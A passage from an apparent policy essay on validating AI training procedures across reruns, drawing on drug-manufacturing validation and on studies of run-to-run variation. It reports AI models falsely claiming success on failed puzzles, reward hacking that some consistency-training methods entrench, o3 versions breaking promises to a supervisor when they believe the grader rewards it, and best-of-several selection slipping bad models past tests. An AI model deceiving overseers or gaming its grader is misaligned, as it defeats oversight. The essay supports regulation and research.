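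Suppose a regulator requires models to admit at least half of their failures. The ordinary models admit 63% on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the share of runs that fall short is

Φ((50 − 63)/19) ≈ 25%.

Anchoring left the average roughly unchanged in this experiment and reduced the standard deviation to about 9, so the share falls to

Φ((50 − 63)/9) ≈ 7%.

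But if the regulator requires 80%, anchoring lowers the share of runs that pass from about 19% to 3%, because fewer runs end far above the average. Making a procedure more consistent helps only if its typical result is already good enough. Anchoring also preserves what the starting model does, so any bad behavior in that model may well persist.

The results were better in a model with 7 billion weights. Across 19 pairs of runs, anchoring reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 28 to 9 points, and the anchored models solved about 7 percentage points more of the puzzles. False claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and silent endings from 21% to 2%. Feng and colleagues fixed their plan for eight of the pairs after seeing the other 11, and those eight showed the same narrowing. They warn that one model on one task is not enough to conclude that anchoring has no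 drawbacks at larger sizes.

The timing of anchoring also matters. When a run had used it from the start, keeping it on for the second half cut the variation among later continuations by more than half, but switching it on at step 150 in a run that had gone without it gave no clear reduction. A regulator who wanted to require anchoring would therefore have to do so before training began, and could not count on it to fix a run that was already going wrong.

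### When the average improves and some runs get worse

Developers usually show that a safety step works by reporting its average effect. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a good example of what an average can leave out. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They use "consistency training" to mean teaching a single model to give similar answers to similar questions, or to the same question asked several times. It doesn't aim to make separate runs alike.

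The researchers first fine-tuned models to misbehave in controlled ways, then tested whether seven kinds of consistency training reduced or increased the misbehaviour. One kind of misbehaviour was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Five of the methods train a model on its own selected answers. In the most successful of these, the model answers each question in several ways, a second model picks the best answer, and the first model trains on it. This method cut the rate of reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points and roughly 20% of the runs got worse. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average reduction of 21.5 points, with 74% of runs improving, which would mean that about a quarter did not.

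These runs combined five starting models with five seeds each, so some of the variation comes from differences between the starting models rather than from chance. Those differences can be large. For example, consistency training raised sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, by about 20 points in one pre-trained model but had almost no effect on a version of that model already trained to follow instructions. A developer who always starts from the same model might see less variation than 28.6 points. Even so, a law that required this treatment because of its average benefit would have made the problem worse in about one run in five.

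Another method looked much more reliable. It trains the model's internal activity to stay the same whether or not the prompt contains a cue that invites misbehaviour, and it reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55 percentage points on average. But across all the experiments, models trained this way averaged only 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the answer-selection methods scored about 52%. A safety step can therefore be repeatable partly because it damages the model, so anyone comparing such steps across reruns needs to measure the model's abilities as well as the behaviour the step is meant to improve.

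### Larger models and missing reruns

The most detailed evidence of unstable behaviour all comes from models far smaller than those in wide use, but the experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that the instability does not disappear as models get larger. Across the 19 ordinary runs of the 7-billion-weight model, the share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 2% to 59%, a wider range than in the smaller model. Abilities also varied more, so the contrast between a stable ability and an unstable behaviour was less clear.

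At 32 billion weights, they asked for reports of failure in the prompt instead of first teaching the model to give them. This tests whether the earlier fine-tuning had caused the instability. Across eight reruns, the models admitted between 6% and 63% of their failures by a strict automatic count, and between 17% and 100% by an estimate based on blind reading of the outputs. The exact rates are uncertain because the two ranges differ so much, but both ranges are wide. The share of puzzles solved also varied, from 30% to 62%.

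That last result differs greatly from Zheng and colleagues' result, in which models of the same size varied by half a point or less on their main score. The length of training may be one reason. The programming models had taken 6,000 steps when the researchers compared them, while the puzzle models had taken 300 and may still have been improving at different speeds. The two experiments also used different starting models, tasks and numbers of seeds, so we can't tell which difference mattered. They do show that a regulator can't assume a large model's score will be stable.

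Some model families may vary much less between runs. Feng and colleagues did not find the same large spread in smaller experiments with Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models. They describe instability in whether models admit failure as something to measure, and don't claim that reinforcement learning always causes it. They also point out that they used puzzles with fixed sets of prompts, which made failure easy to define but can't show how common the problem is in products people use. They compared the models after a fixed number of steps, when training may not have settled.

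None of these studies reran a frontier-scale model, and no public reruns of such models appear to exist. The largest models in the earlier work listed by van der Wal and colleagues were ten with 7 billion weights, which their makers had not released. Results from smaller models may not carry over. Africa and Mani found that the answer-selection methods, which had reduced reward hacking on average in smaller models, increased it by an average of 23 points at 70 billion weights, and none of the ten runs improved. They tested each combination of model and method only once at that size, so the reversal may not hold up.

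Measuring this variation in frontier models would take a lot of compute. Each of Zheng and colleagues' main 32-billion-weight runs used 256 chips for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 chip-hours, and pre-training a frontier model takes vastly more. But a developer could learn something useful without repeating pre-training. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the widest differences in behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, and continuing a run from its midpoint exposed some of them. A frontier developer could save a model partway through post-training, finish the training several times and publish how much the resulting models differed in deception, admission of failure and obedience to limits. This would miss any variation that arises earlier, but it would give regulators their first public measurements from the models they most want to regulate.

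## How drug regulators approve a process whose batches vary

Drug makers also get different results from the same procedure, because the raw materials, the staff and even the humidity can change from one batch to the next. Regulators still approve their manufacturing processes, which makes drug law an obvious precedent for approving a training procedure. Drug law requires process validation, meaning a maker must gather evidence that its process consistently produces acceptable batches, but it also requires tests on every batch.

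### Contaminated fluids and the limits of testing

American drug makers have had a legal duty to follow good manufacturing practice since 1963. Congress imposed it after accidents that injured and killed people, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Literature Review Pharmaceutical Process Validation*. The early rules left much unspecified, and contaminated intravenous fluids exposed the gaps. The congressional auditor GAO reported in 1976 that manufacturers had recalled 608 fluid products in about ten years, after distributing more than 43 million containers. Hospitals linked 54 deaths and 410 injuries to contaminated products, though FDA officials cautioned that nobody had proved the fluids were the cause.

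Most of those deaths involved one company, Abbott. In October 1970 a hospital reported five cases of blood poisoning among patients who had received its fluids. The following January, FDA examined the sterility testing at Abbott's two plants and found nothing wrong with it. Investigators from the Center for Disease Control then found bacteria in the bottles' screw caps and showed that simply handling a cap often moved the bacteria into the fluid. Hospitals had reported about 300 cases by the time Abbott recalled 105 products in March 1971. The final count was 412 cases, and 50 of those patients died.

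A later inspection of one plant showed how the tests could have missed the problem. Staff took their samples straight after sterilisation, before several further steps, so even a perfectly conducted test could not detect bacteria that got in afterwards. The plant also rinsed sterilised bottles in town water that it had not disinfected.

Sampling at the right point would have helped only so much, because a sterility test uses up the containers it examines and a maker can spare only a few. Suppose 1% of the containers in a large batch are contaminated and the maker tests 20. The batch passes if all 20 happen to be clean, which has a probability of

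(1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 82%.

According to FDA's guidance on sterile drugs, a batch in which 0.1% of containers are contaminated passes testing 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching contamination in 1% of containers, the maker would have to use up 299 containers from every batch in testing.

The other way to gain confidence is to show that the process kills any microbes that get in. Cutter, another manufacturer, changed its sterilisation cycle in September 1972, and the new cycle put more pressure on the seal between bottle and stopper. When patients fell ill the next year, FDA inspectors found that Cutter had never proved the new cycle effective and still had no standard for bacteria in its cooling water. Hospitals associated four deaths with the products Cutter recalled.

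In 1976, FDA proposed special rules for these fluids, including formal requirements for validating critical steps such as sterilisation (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2018). It never finalised those rules, but its general manufacturing rules, revised in 1978, now require validation for all kinds of drugs.

### Design, qualification and verification

FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) describes the current approach. It defines validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish that the process can consistently deliver a good product. Manufacturers must validate their processes, but they may use methods other than those FDA recommends. A drug is legally adulterated if its manufacturer did not follow good manufacturing practice, so a batch can be illegal even if every tablet in it is sound.

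The work has three stages. In the first, process design, the maker develops the process in the laboratory and small pilot plants. It runs experiments that vary several inputs at once, because two changes together can have an effect that neither has alone. It uses the results to set limits for materials and equipment. FDA accepts that the maker won't yet know the full range of variation it will meet in commercial production.

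Process qualification tests the design at full scale. The maker checks the building and equipment, then produces commercial batches under normal conditions with its usual staff, taking more samples than in routine production. It must first write a protocol that specifies the tests, the statistical methods and the results it will accept. It can leave out a bad result only if it documents a scientific reason. The maker normally has to complete this stage before it sells anything.

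The last stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as the maker sells the drug. The maker keeps sampling heavily until it has enough data to estimate how much batches vary, then adjusts the sampling to fit that estimate. FDA expects variation from sources that nobody saw during development, so the maker has to watch for drift and investigate it. A process can therefore lose its validated status after it has qualified.

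### Linking a setting to a property

In drug manufacturing, a critical quality attribute is a property that must stay within limits for the drug to be safe and effective. A critical process parameter is a setting whose variation affects such a property. The FDA prefers to treat "critical" as a matter of degree, with tighter control where the risk is higher.

Sterilising a bottle of intravenous fluid shows how the two connect. The attribute is sterility, and one of the parameters is the time the bottle spends at 121 °C. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes official drug standards, works through an example in USP's *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*. Let D be the time it takes to kill 90% of the microbes present. The number left after t minutes is then

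N(t) = N(0) × 10^(−t/D).

If D is 1.5 minutes and each bottle starts with 100 microbes, 12 minutes of heat leaves

100 × 10^(−12/1.5) = 100 × 10^(−8) = 10^(−6),

or one chance in a million that a bottle contains a survivor. That is the accepted standard for injectable products sterilised in their final containers. Ten minutes would leave a chance of about 1 in 46,000, so 12 minutes is the lower limit. The upper limit depends on how much heat the fluid can take before it degrades.

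The same formula shows why the maker must also control what happens before sterilisation. If a bottle started with a million equally tough microbes instead of 100, the same 12 minutes would leave a 1 in 100 chance of a survivor.

Makers extrapolate to the one-in-a-million figure from how fast heat kills spores, because confirming it by counting contaminated bottles would mean testing about three million and finding none, by the zero-failure bound. The maker places heat-resistant spores and temperature sensors in a fully loaded steriliser, including the spots that heat reaches last, and measures how fast the spores die while there are still enough to count. The spores have to be harder to kill than the microbes normally found in the product, so that any error is likely to be on the safe side. The conclusion depends on the killing rate staying the same at contamination levels too low to observe.

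Some drugs can't survive this treatment, so the maker sterilises the parts separately and assembles them in very clean conditions. According to PDA Letter, FDA once stated in a proposed rule that makers could validate such methods only to one contaminated unit in 1,000. Even in a mature industry with good measurements, this assurance was a thousand times weaker than with a final step of known killing power.

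### The custom of three batches

For many years drug companies treated three good batches in a row as proof that a process was valid. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey described at least three consecutive batches as a requirement for validating the process for a new product. But FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* states that neither the agency's rules nor its policy sets a minimum number. The FDA acknowledges that its own earlier guidance helped spread the idea, and it now expects each maker to justify the number it chooses.

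Three successes prove little by themselves. By the zero-failure bound, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%.

Yang, in *Process Validation*, likewise points out that after three good batches, the chance that future ones will pass "remains unknown".

A small number of batches makes more sense as a final check on a process that the maker already understands. In *Stage 2 Process Validation*, Bryder, Etling and colleagues, who work mostly for large drug companies, propose a way to judge this. The maker rates its knowledge of the product, its understanding of the process and the quality of its controls, then combines the ratings into one of five levels of remaining risk. More risk calls for more batches, but at the two highest levels they recommend going back to development first, because extra batches can't make up for a poorly understood process. They also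 accept that a maker won't have a meaningful figure for the variation between batches until commercial production is under way.

Bayesian statistics can put a number on what earlier knowledge is worth. Suppose a maker wants to be 95% sure that at least 90% of its batches will pass, and begins by treating every pass rate as equally likely. After n good batches and no bad ones, the probability that the true rate is above 90% is

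1 − 0.9^(n+1),

so it needs 28 good batches. If its development work deserves as much weight as 20 good batches, it needs only eight more. Somebody has to decide that the laboratory evidence is worth 20 batches, and if the full-scale process behaves differently, the maker will be far too confident.

Companies can also validate an older process from its production history. In the Barr case, Judge Alfred Wolin ruled that five batches were too few for this. He thought companies should aim for 20 to 30, since nobody had tested those batches as intensively as new ones. But he refused to set an exact minimum, because he thought any figure would be arbitrary, might encourage some companies to do less than they already did, and would make this method impossible for drugs that companies rarely produce.

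### Each batch can still fail

Even after a maker validates its process, FDA's rules require laboratory evidence that each batch meets its final specifications before release. The maker must reject a batch that fails, although it can sometimes rework the material and test it again. When a batch fails or shows an unexplained discrepancy, the maker must investigate whether other batches have the same problem.

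The best-known exception is parametric release, in which records from a validated process, such as the time and temperature of sterilisation, replace a test on the product. Pharmaceutical Technology (2019) calls it "the most evolved state of validation". Parametric release is reasonable for heat sterilisation because the records are better evidence of sterility than a test of 20 bottles, but it would not be reasonable for a process whose settings predicted the result poorly.

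A drug maker may be tempted to repeat a failed test until a bad batch passes by luck, just as a device maker might retrain its software until a version passes.

The Barr case was largely about retesting after a failed test. The government asked the court to make Barr, a generic drug maker, suspend or recall many of its drugs. When a sample failed and Barr's laboratory could find no error, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average passed. The judge ruled that Barr could not rely on this fixed formula, because the right amount of retesting depends on the history of the product and the batch. He also warned that averages hide variation. If the acceptable range is 90 to 110, results of 89, 89 and 92 have a passing average of 90, even though two of the three fail.

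The judge also rejected as extreme the government's position that a single unexplained bad result should be enough to reject a batch. Under his ruling, the maker must first investigate whether the laboratory made a mistake. If it did, a new test can replace the old one. If the cause remains unclear, the maker can do more tests, but it must decide beforehand when to stop and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then. FDA included parts of the ruling in its guide for inspecting laboratories, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

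FDA is stricter about sterility. If the evidence about a positive test is inconclusive, it expects the maker to reject the batch. This makes sense because bacteria in an injected drug are usually more dangerous than a slightly weak tablet. A regulator of AI models would also have to decide how strict to be about each kind of failure. It might require more tests after an unexplained arithmetic error, but if a model tried to disable monitoring and nobody knew why, it might hold the model back until the developer found the cause.

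Under the ruling on validation studies, a drug maker that relies on past production has to include every batch from the period, unless it documents a good reason for leaving one out. This is a precedent for making AI developers report the runs they discard.

### Changed processes and living cells

Drug makers often change a process after approval. FDA expects the maker to describe and justify the change, plan how to introduce it, and get its own quality department to approve it first. The maker must also notify FDA of some changes beforehand. If the change could affect the product, the maker may have to repeat some of the design and qualification work. Cutter's new sterilisation cycle shows why this work matters, because the company changed the heat and pressure without evidence that the seals would hold.

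Biological products such as antibodies and vaccines are harder to judge because living cells make them. Two versions of a large protein can differ in ways that tests only partly reveal. FDA recommends especially close control of the process when the maker can't readily measure an attribute, or can't identify well-defined attributes at all. When the process changes, regulators in the United States and Europe ask for a comparability study under the international guideline Q5E, in which the maker tests the old and new versions side by side. The versions must be highly similar, though not identical, and the maker has to know enough to show that any remaining differences won't harm patients. If laboratory tests can't settle this, the maker may have to run studies in animals or people.

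Personalised cell therapies are an extreme case of batch variation. In CAR-T treatment for blood cancers, doctors collect a patient's own immune cells. The maker adds a gene that helps the cells recognise the cancer, grows them and sends them back. Each batch treats one patient and starts from that patient's cells, which may be far weaker than another patient's because of earlier chemotherapy. The maker can control the equipment, the growth medium and the timing, but not the condition of the cells it receives. It also can't use much of a batch for testing, because the patient needs it. More of the assurance of quality therefore has to come from the validated process, though the maker still tests each batch for properties such as the share of living cells.

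When such a batch fails its specification, discarding it may leave the patient without treatment, because the patient may be too ill to give more cells or wait for a second attempt. The maker cannot sell the failed batch as the approved product, but in the United States it can ask to supply the batch through expanded access, a route for treating seriously ill patients with products that the FDA has not approved. European manufacturing guidelines allow a failed batch to be used in exceptional cases, to avoid an immediate and significant hazard to the patient. The doctor weighs the known defect against the lack of alternatives.

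FDA makes a related exception for some ordinary drugs. Its *Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products and Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* allows a maker to release batches one at a time, before completing the usual validation set, if the drug is for a rare disease or decays within hours. Each batch must still pass its own tests, and the maker must monitor the batches it has sold and respond quickly to signs of a problem.

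The flexibility given to failed cell therapies is a weak precedent for AI models, although a developer could argue that its model is also a single costly batch. The patient who takes the risk of a failed cell therapy may die without it. If a developer releases a model that failed its safety tests, most of the people at risk have not agreed to that risk, and many already have other models to use.

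### One batch, copied to millions

The drug approach fits model training best when a developer repeats a procedure many times and can measure the result. A company that fine-tunes the same base model for hundreds of customers is nearly in the position of a drug maker. The company could vary the settings in small experiments, qualify the procedure on a planned set of runs, and then track each new model. The 20 reruns by Feng and colleagues resemble a qualification study, and the process they studied would fail if the specification required models to admit most of their failures.

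Frontier models are different because a developer may produce only one final model by a given procedure. Suppose 1% of batches are bad but pass the tests. A drug maker that supplies a million patients a year from 100 equal batches would give a bad product to about 10,000 of them in an average year. A developer with one model and a million users has a 99% chance of exposing nobody and a 1% chance of exposing everyone. The average number of people exposed is the same, but the drug maker can learn from the first bad batch and recall it while most patients are using good ones, whereas the developer has no other model from that procedure to switch users to.

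Continued verification also loses much of its value, because it depends on repeated results from a stable process, and a frontier developer usually changes its data and methods before the next large run. A drug regulator would treat each new model as the product of a changed process and require the developer to show comparability each time.

Drug regulators began regulating the manufacturing process partly because a tester who examines 20 bottles has to guess about the rest of the batch. This reason is weaker for AI because all copies of a model are identical, although testers still can't try every prompt.

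Drug regulators also have agreed specifications and standard tests. A tablet's strength, for example, must fall within a published range. No such range exists for a model's honesty or obedience to limits. Defenders of training rules can answer that when a drug's attributes are poorly defined, the FDA demands closer control of the manufacturing process, so difficulty in measuring a model is a reason to regulate its training.

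This is a good argument, but drug makers can rely on it only because they measure the effect of the process some other way. To show that a purification step removes viruses, for example, a maker adds virus to a small-scale version of the step and measures how much is left. Africa and Mani did something similar when they planted misbehaviour in models and tried to remove it, but even their most successful answer-selection method sometimes made matters worse. AI researchers also can't copy the practice of testing with spores that are tougher than ordinary microbes, because nobody knows whether planted misbehaviour is harder or easier to remove than misbehaviour that arises by itself.

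The biggest difference is how well people understand the link between settings and results. A steriliser's operator can predict how much two minutes less heat will raise the risk, and can set a limit with a margin. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, a change in rounding alone could turn a model that admitted most of its failures into one that admitted few. A regulator can't set a safe range for a parameter when changes too small to appear in most written procedures have effects that large. Some settings have steadier effects, such as the choice of reward in the programming experiments by Zheng and colleagues, and those are better candidates for limits.

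### Starting from poor knowledge

People who want to regulate training can reply that drug regulation also began before anyone understood the processes well, and the record from the 1970s supports them. In December 1972, Cutter asked FDA what standard its cooling water should meet. There was no industry standard, and FDA's manufacturing rules had no specific guidance on water quality. Officials replied that the water must be sterile and suggested ways to ensure this, but gave no microbiological specification. GAO found that FDA itself considered its rules inadequate for these products. If FDA had waited for complete knowledge, it would have had no basis for inspecting the plants.

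The reply is persuasive about duties to keep records, investigate failures and prove that a change works, but less so about approving a process as safe. Food scientists had studied how heat kills bacteria since the 1920s, so the fluid makers had a well-tested theory to draw on, though some applied it badly. Hospitals could also culture a patient's blood, find an unusual organism and look for the same one in the bottle. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training produces honesty and no equally clear way to trace a harm to a training step.

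FDA's next step would be easier to copy. In May and June 1973 it inspected all ten plants of the four companies that made these fluids, partly to find violations and partly to learn how the work was done. It found that companies differed substantially in how they tested for sterility and fever-causing substances, and that some had no schedule for cleaning major equipment. It used these findings to draft its rules. Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could likewise survey them all and, before setting any limits, compare how each measures variation between its runs.

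## How many training runs it would take to validate a procedure

A regulator who copied the old drug custom of three good batches would ask an AI developer for three good training runs. But as with drug batches, three successes leave a failure rate of up to 63% plausible. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs pass, the developer needs n clean runs, where

0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

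which means 59 runs. Even a good procedure could easily fall short of this. One that passes 99% of the time has only a 0.99^59 ≈ 55% chance of producing 59 clean runs in a row. If the regulator allows one failure, the developer needs 93 runs for the same assurance.

Three runs are more useful for catching a bad procedure than for validating a good one. A procedure that fails half the time has an 88% chance of failing at least once in three runs. A regulator could sensibly ask for three runs to reject the worst procedures, as long as nobody treats passing all three as validation.

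### What the runs would cost

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on training its Grok 4 model. It got the same figure from the price of renting the chips and from the price of buying and powering them. The estimate is still quite uncertain, because both methods use the same count of chip-hours, which Epoch AI worked out from vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though developers may have paid more for later runs without saying so. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

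| Clean runs | Share of runs that pass, at 95% confidence | Cost at $490 million per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% | $1.5 billion |
| 14 | at least 80% | $6.9 billion |
| 29 | at least 90% | $14 billion |
| 59 | at least 95% | $29 billion |
| 299 | at least 99% | $147 billion |

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, 59 runs of this size would cost almost as much as the company spends on computing in nine months. A drug maker can sell its validation batches once they pass, but a developer would have 59 nearly identical models and need only one. It would also have to repeat the runs when it changed the procedure.

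Three runs are much more affordable. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Training each of those models three times would have added about $1 billion, or 20%, to the total. Most of the other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Developers are therefore used to paying for runs they never release, although an experiment with a different procedure doesn't count as a rerun.

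### Three runs and the size of the spread

A developer might use a few runs to estimate how much the results vary, instead of counting passes and failures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tried this while fine-tuning a model of 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

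Three results say very little about the true standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, statisticians can calculate a 95% interval for it using two values from the chi-square distribution, 7.38 and 0.0506:

4.4 × √(2/7.38) ≈ 2.3 and 4.4 × √(2/0.0506) ≈ 27.7.

Suppose a regulator would reject any model that scored more than 10 points below the average. Fewer than one run in 100,000 would fail if the standard deviation were 2.3, but about 36% would fail if it were 27.7. The three runs are consistent with either value. Ten runs would narrow the interval for the standard deviation to between 0.69 and 1.83 times the estimate, and 20 runs would narrow it to between 0.76 and 1.46 times.

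The scores may not follow a normal distribution. Two runs scored close together and one far below, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that training occasionally fails, rather than that scores scatter evenly. The low-scoring model did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. If one run in three fails this way, an average and a standard deviation describe the procedure badly. But one failure in three runs is compatible with any failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

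Some behaviour hardly changed between the three runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, which was the purpose of the training, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. A developer may therefore need far fewer runs to support claims about some properties than about others.

The extra runs also led Kirouane and Petrocheilos to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down from earlier experiments. They had compared versions of their training method using one run each, and the 7.7-point gap between seeds was larger than any difference they had found. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were beyond their budget. A regulator who wants to require a training step because it improves safety by a few points would need experiments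 of a similar size.

### Kalai's simulated worlds

In a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing a training process by running it many times in simulation. The process is a human-written program that produces a model. Testers would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. They would run the whole process in each environment, let the resulting model act there, and use a small program to decide whether it had failed. Failures could include unfair decisions, an AI system taking control, or a simulated criminal using the model to kill everyone.

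If the process fails in a randomly chosen environment with probability e, it passes n independent environments with probability

(1 − e)^n.

A process that fails at least 5% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing in all 59 environments. Each environment requires a new training run, so the result accounts for random variation between training runs as well as differences between environments. Testers can also let a simulated disaster run to its end, which they can't do in reality. A model trained entirely inside a simulation might also be less able to detect that it is being tested, because its training included nothing outside the simulation.

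The guarantee applies to new environments drawn from the same distribution, but the regulator wants to know about the real world. Kalai says the testers therefore need a distribution "from which the real world is a plausible sample". A broad range of environments is more likely to meet this condition than one detailed simulation, which gives no guarantee if it misrepresents the world. Kalai compares this approach to trying a treatment on many humans, or even animals, before relying on it for one person.

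No experiment inside the simulations can show that this assumption is true. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the real world differs from all the environments in some important way, and that the process might always fail if it does. Even if e is only 5%, the chance of failure in reality could be as high as

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 ≈ 34%.

Adding more environments of the same kind lowers e but leaves the 30% unchanged. The environments may not be independent either. If one team builds every environment with the same software, a danger the team never thought of will be missing from all of them.

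The approach is also expensive, as Kalai acknowledges, because every environment needs its own training data and its own training run. Testers could probably apply it only to small models for the foreseeable future. It might be most useful for comparing training methods, since a method that often fails in simple simulations is a poor choice for a large run.

### Small models as stand-ins

Rerunning small models is the cheapest substitute for rerunning a large one. Zheng and colleagues' main runs used models with 32 billion weights and took roughly 11,000 chip-hours each. At about $2 per chip-hour, 59 such runs would cost around $1.3 million.

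A small run can't follow exactly the same procedure as a large one, because the best settings depend on size. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion weights and worked out how the best learning rate changes. For a fixed amount of data, and with the batch size also adjusted to its best value, it falls in proportion to

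N^(−0.417),

where N is the number of weights. The largest of their models therefore needs less than a quarter of the learning rate that suits the smallest. A developer who copies the large run's settings will train the small model badly, and one who adjusts them is testing a slightly different procedure.

Variation at one model size also poorly predicts variation at another when an ability appears in some runs and not in others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump in ability or a smooth improvement,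 depending on the seeds.

They found the same two groups in language models. They took a model with 500 million weights, replaced some of the weights with random numbers, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the retrained models scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently from the same mixture.

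Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that larger models acquire abilities earlier. They examined ten pre-training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs learned to do this at both 160 million and 410 million weights, though at different times, while some runs at the smaller sizes never learned. When a model learned, the ability appeared abruptly, as parts of the network began to attend to the relevant earlier words.

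The small models in these experiments varied more than the large ones, but large models may not be more consistent in practice, because they also get harder tasks. If an ability appears in a fraction p of runs, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no result is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 percentage points when p is 1% or 99% and 50 points when p is 50%. Small models that all lack a dangerous ability will look perfectly consistent, while at a larger size half the runs may acquire it. Feng and colleagues also found a wider range of false success reports in a larger model.

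Measures of average quality can also hide differences between runs. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight pre-training runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights gave very different scores on some standard tests, even when only the initial weights changed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed relatively stable, so a developer who measured only perplexity would have greatly underestimated how much the runs differed.

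Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a larger model's training run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. A developer could follow this advice by rerunning the procedure at several sizes and reporting how both change. The developer would still need enough runs at each size to catch uncommon outcomes. If one run in ten acquires a dangerous ability at a given size, three reruns will miss it 73% of the time and ten will miss it 35% of the time.

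### Repeating only part of the training

A developer can avoid the problem of size by keeping the full-sized model and repeating only its post-training. Post-training used to cost little compared with pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, so 59 repeats would have cost about $118 million. Since late 2024, however, developers have found ways to use far more compute in post-training. At a hypothetical $100 million each, 59 repeats would cost $5.9 billion.

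These repeats leave out the variation that comes from pre-training. If the two stages contribute independently, the total standard deviation is

√(σ_pre² + σ_post²).

Suppose pre-training contributes 10 points and post-training 5. The total is about 11 points, but a developer who always starts from the same pre-trained model will see only 5. That figure is right if the developer plans to build all its products on that model, but far too low if it wants approval for a procedure that it will use to pre-train new ones.

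Branching, in which the developer finishes training several times from one saved checkpoint, takes even less compute. The branches that Feng and colleagues made usually varied less than full reruns. How much branches vary depends on when the developer saves the checkpoint, because every branch inherits what the model had learned by then.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show how much can change between two such points. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or whatever it believed the grader (the program that scores its answers) would reward. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another on documents describing one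 that rewards honesty. Both copies then received a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

With a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, while the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If a developer branched from the late version, every branch would start out highly sensitive to the grader. The branches might then agree closely only because they shared a fault, and the developer could not tell from their agreement how often the procedure produces that fault. Branching from the early version would cost more but give the developer more information. Højmark and colleagues studied a single run, so their results show when the behaviour grew but not how much it varies between runs. A regulator who accepts branching as evidence should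 at least ask for branches from several points, including one before the stage that the developer thinks matters most.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Once a developer has several models from the same procedure, it will naturally want to release the best one. This can undermine a test. Suppose a bad model passes a safety test 10% of the time and a developer trains seven models, all of them bad. The chance that at least one passes is

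1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%.

A regulator who sees only the model that passed will think the test had a 10% error rate.

Trying again after a failure is not always wrong, though. Suppose good models always pass, and the developer keeps training until one does. If half of all runs are good, the chance that the released model is bad is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9%.

This doesn't depend on how many attempts the developer made. But if only 5% of runs are good, the same calculation gives 66%. Nobody knows the true share in advance, and the discarded runs are the best evidence of it. One failure before a pass is little cause for alarm, but six suggest that good runs are rare and that the seventh model probably passed by luck.

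Discarding a failed model and starting again is also safer than training the same model until it passes. With each new run, a bad model still has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer uses the test to adjust the training, the model may learn to pass without becoming safer, and the 10% figure no longer applies.

A regulator could require developers to report every run and set a stricter test when there are more candidates. To keep the overall chance of passing a bad model at 10% across seven attempts, the chance on each attempt must be about 1.5%, since 1 − 0.9^(1/7) ≈ 0.015. This rule works only if developers report honestly and the definition of a run includes branches and runs they stopped early.

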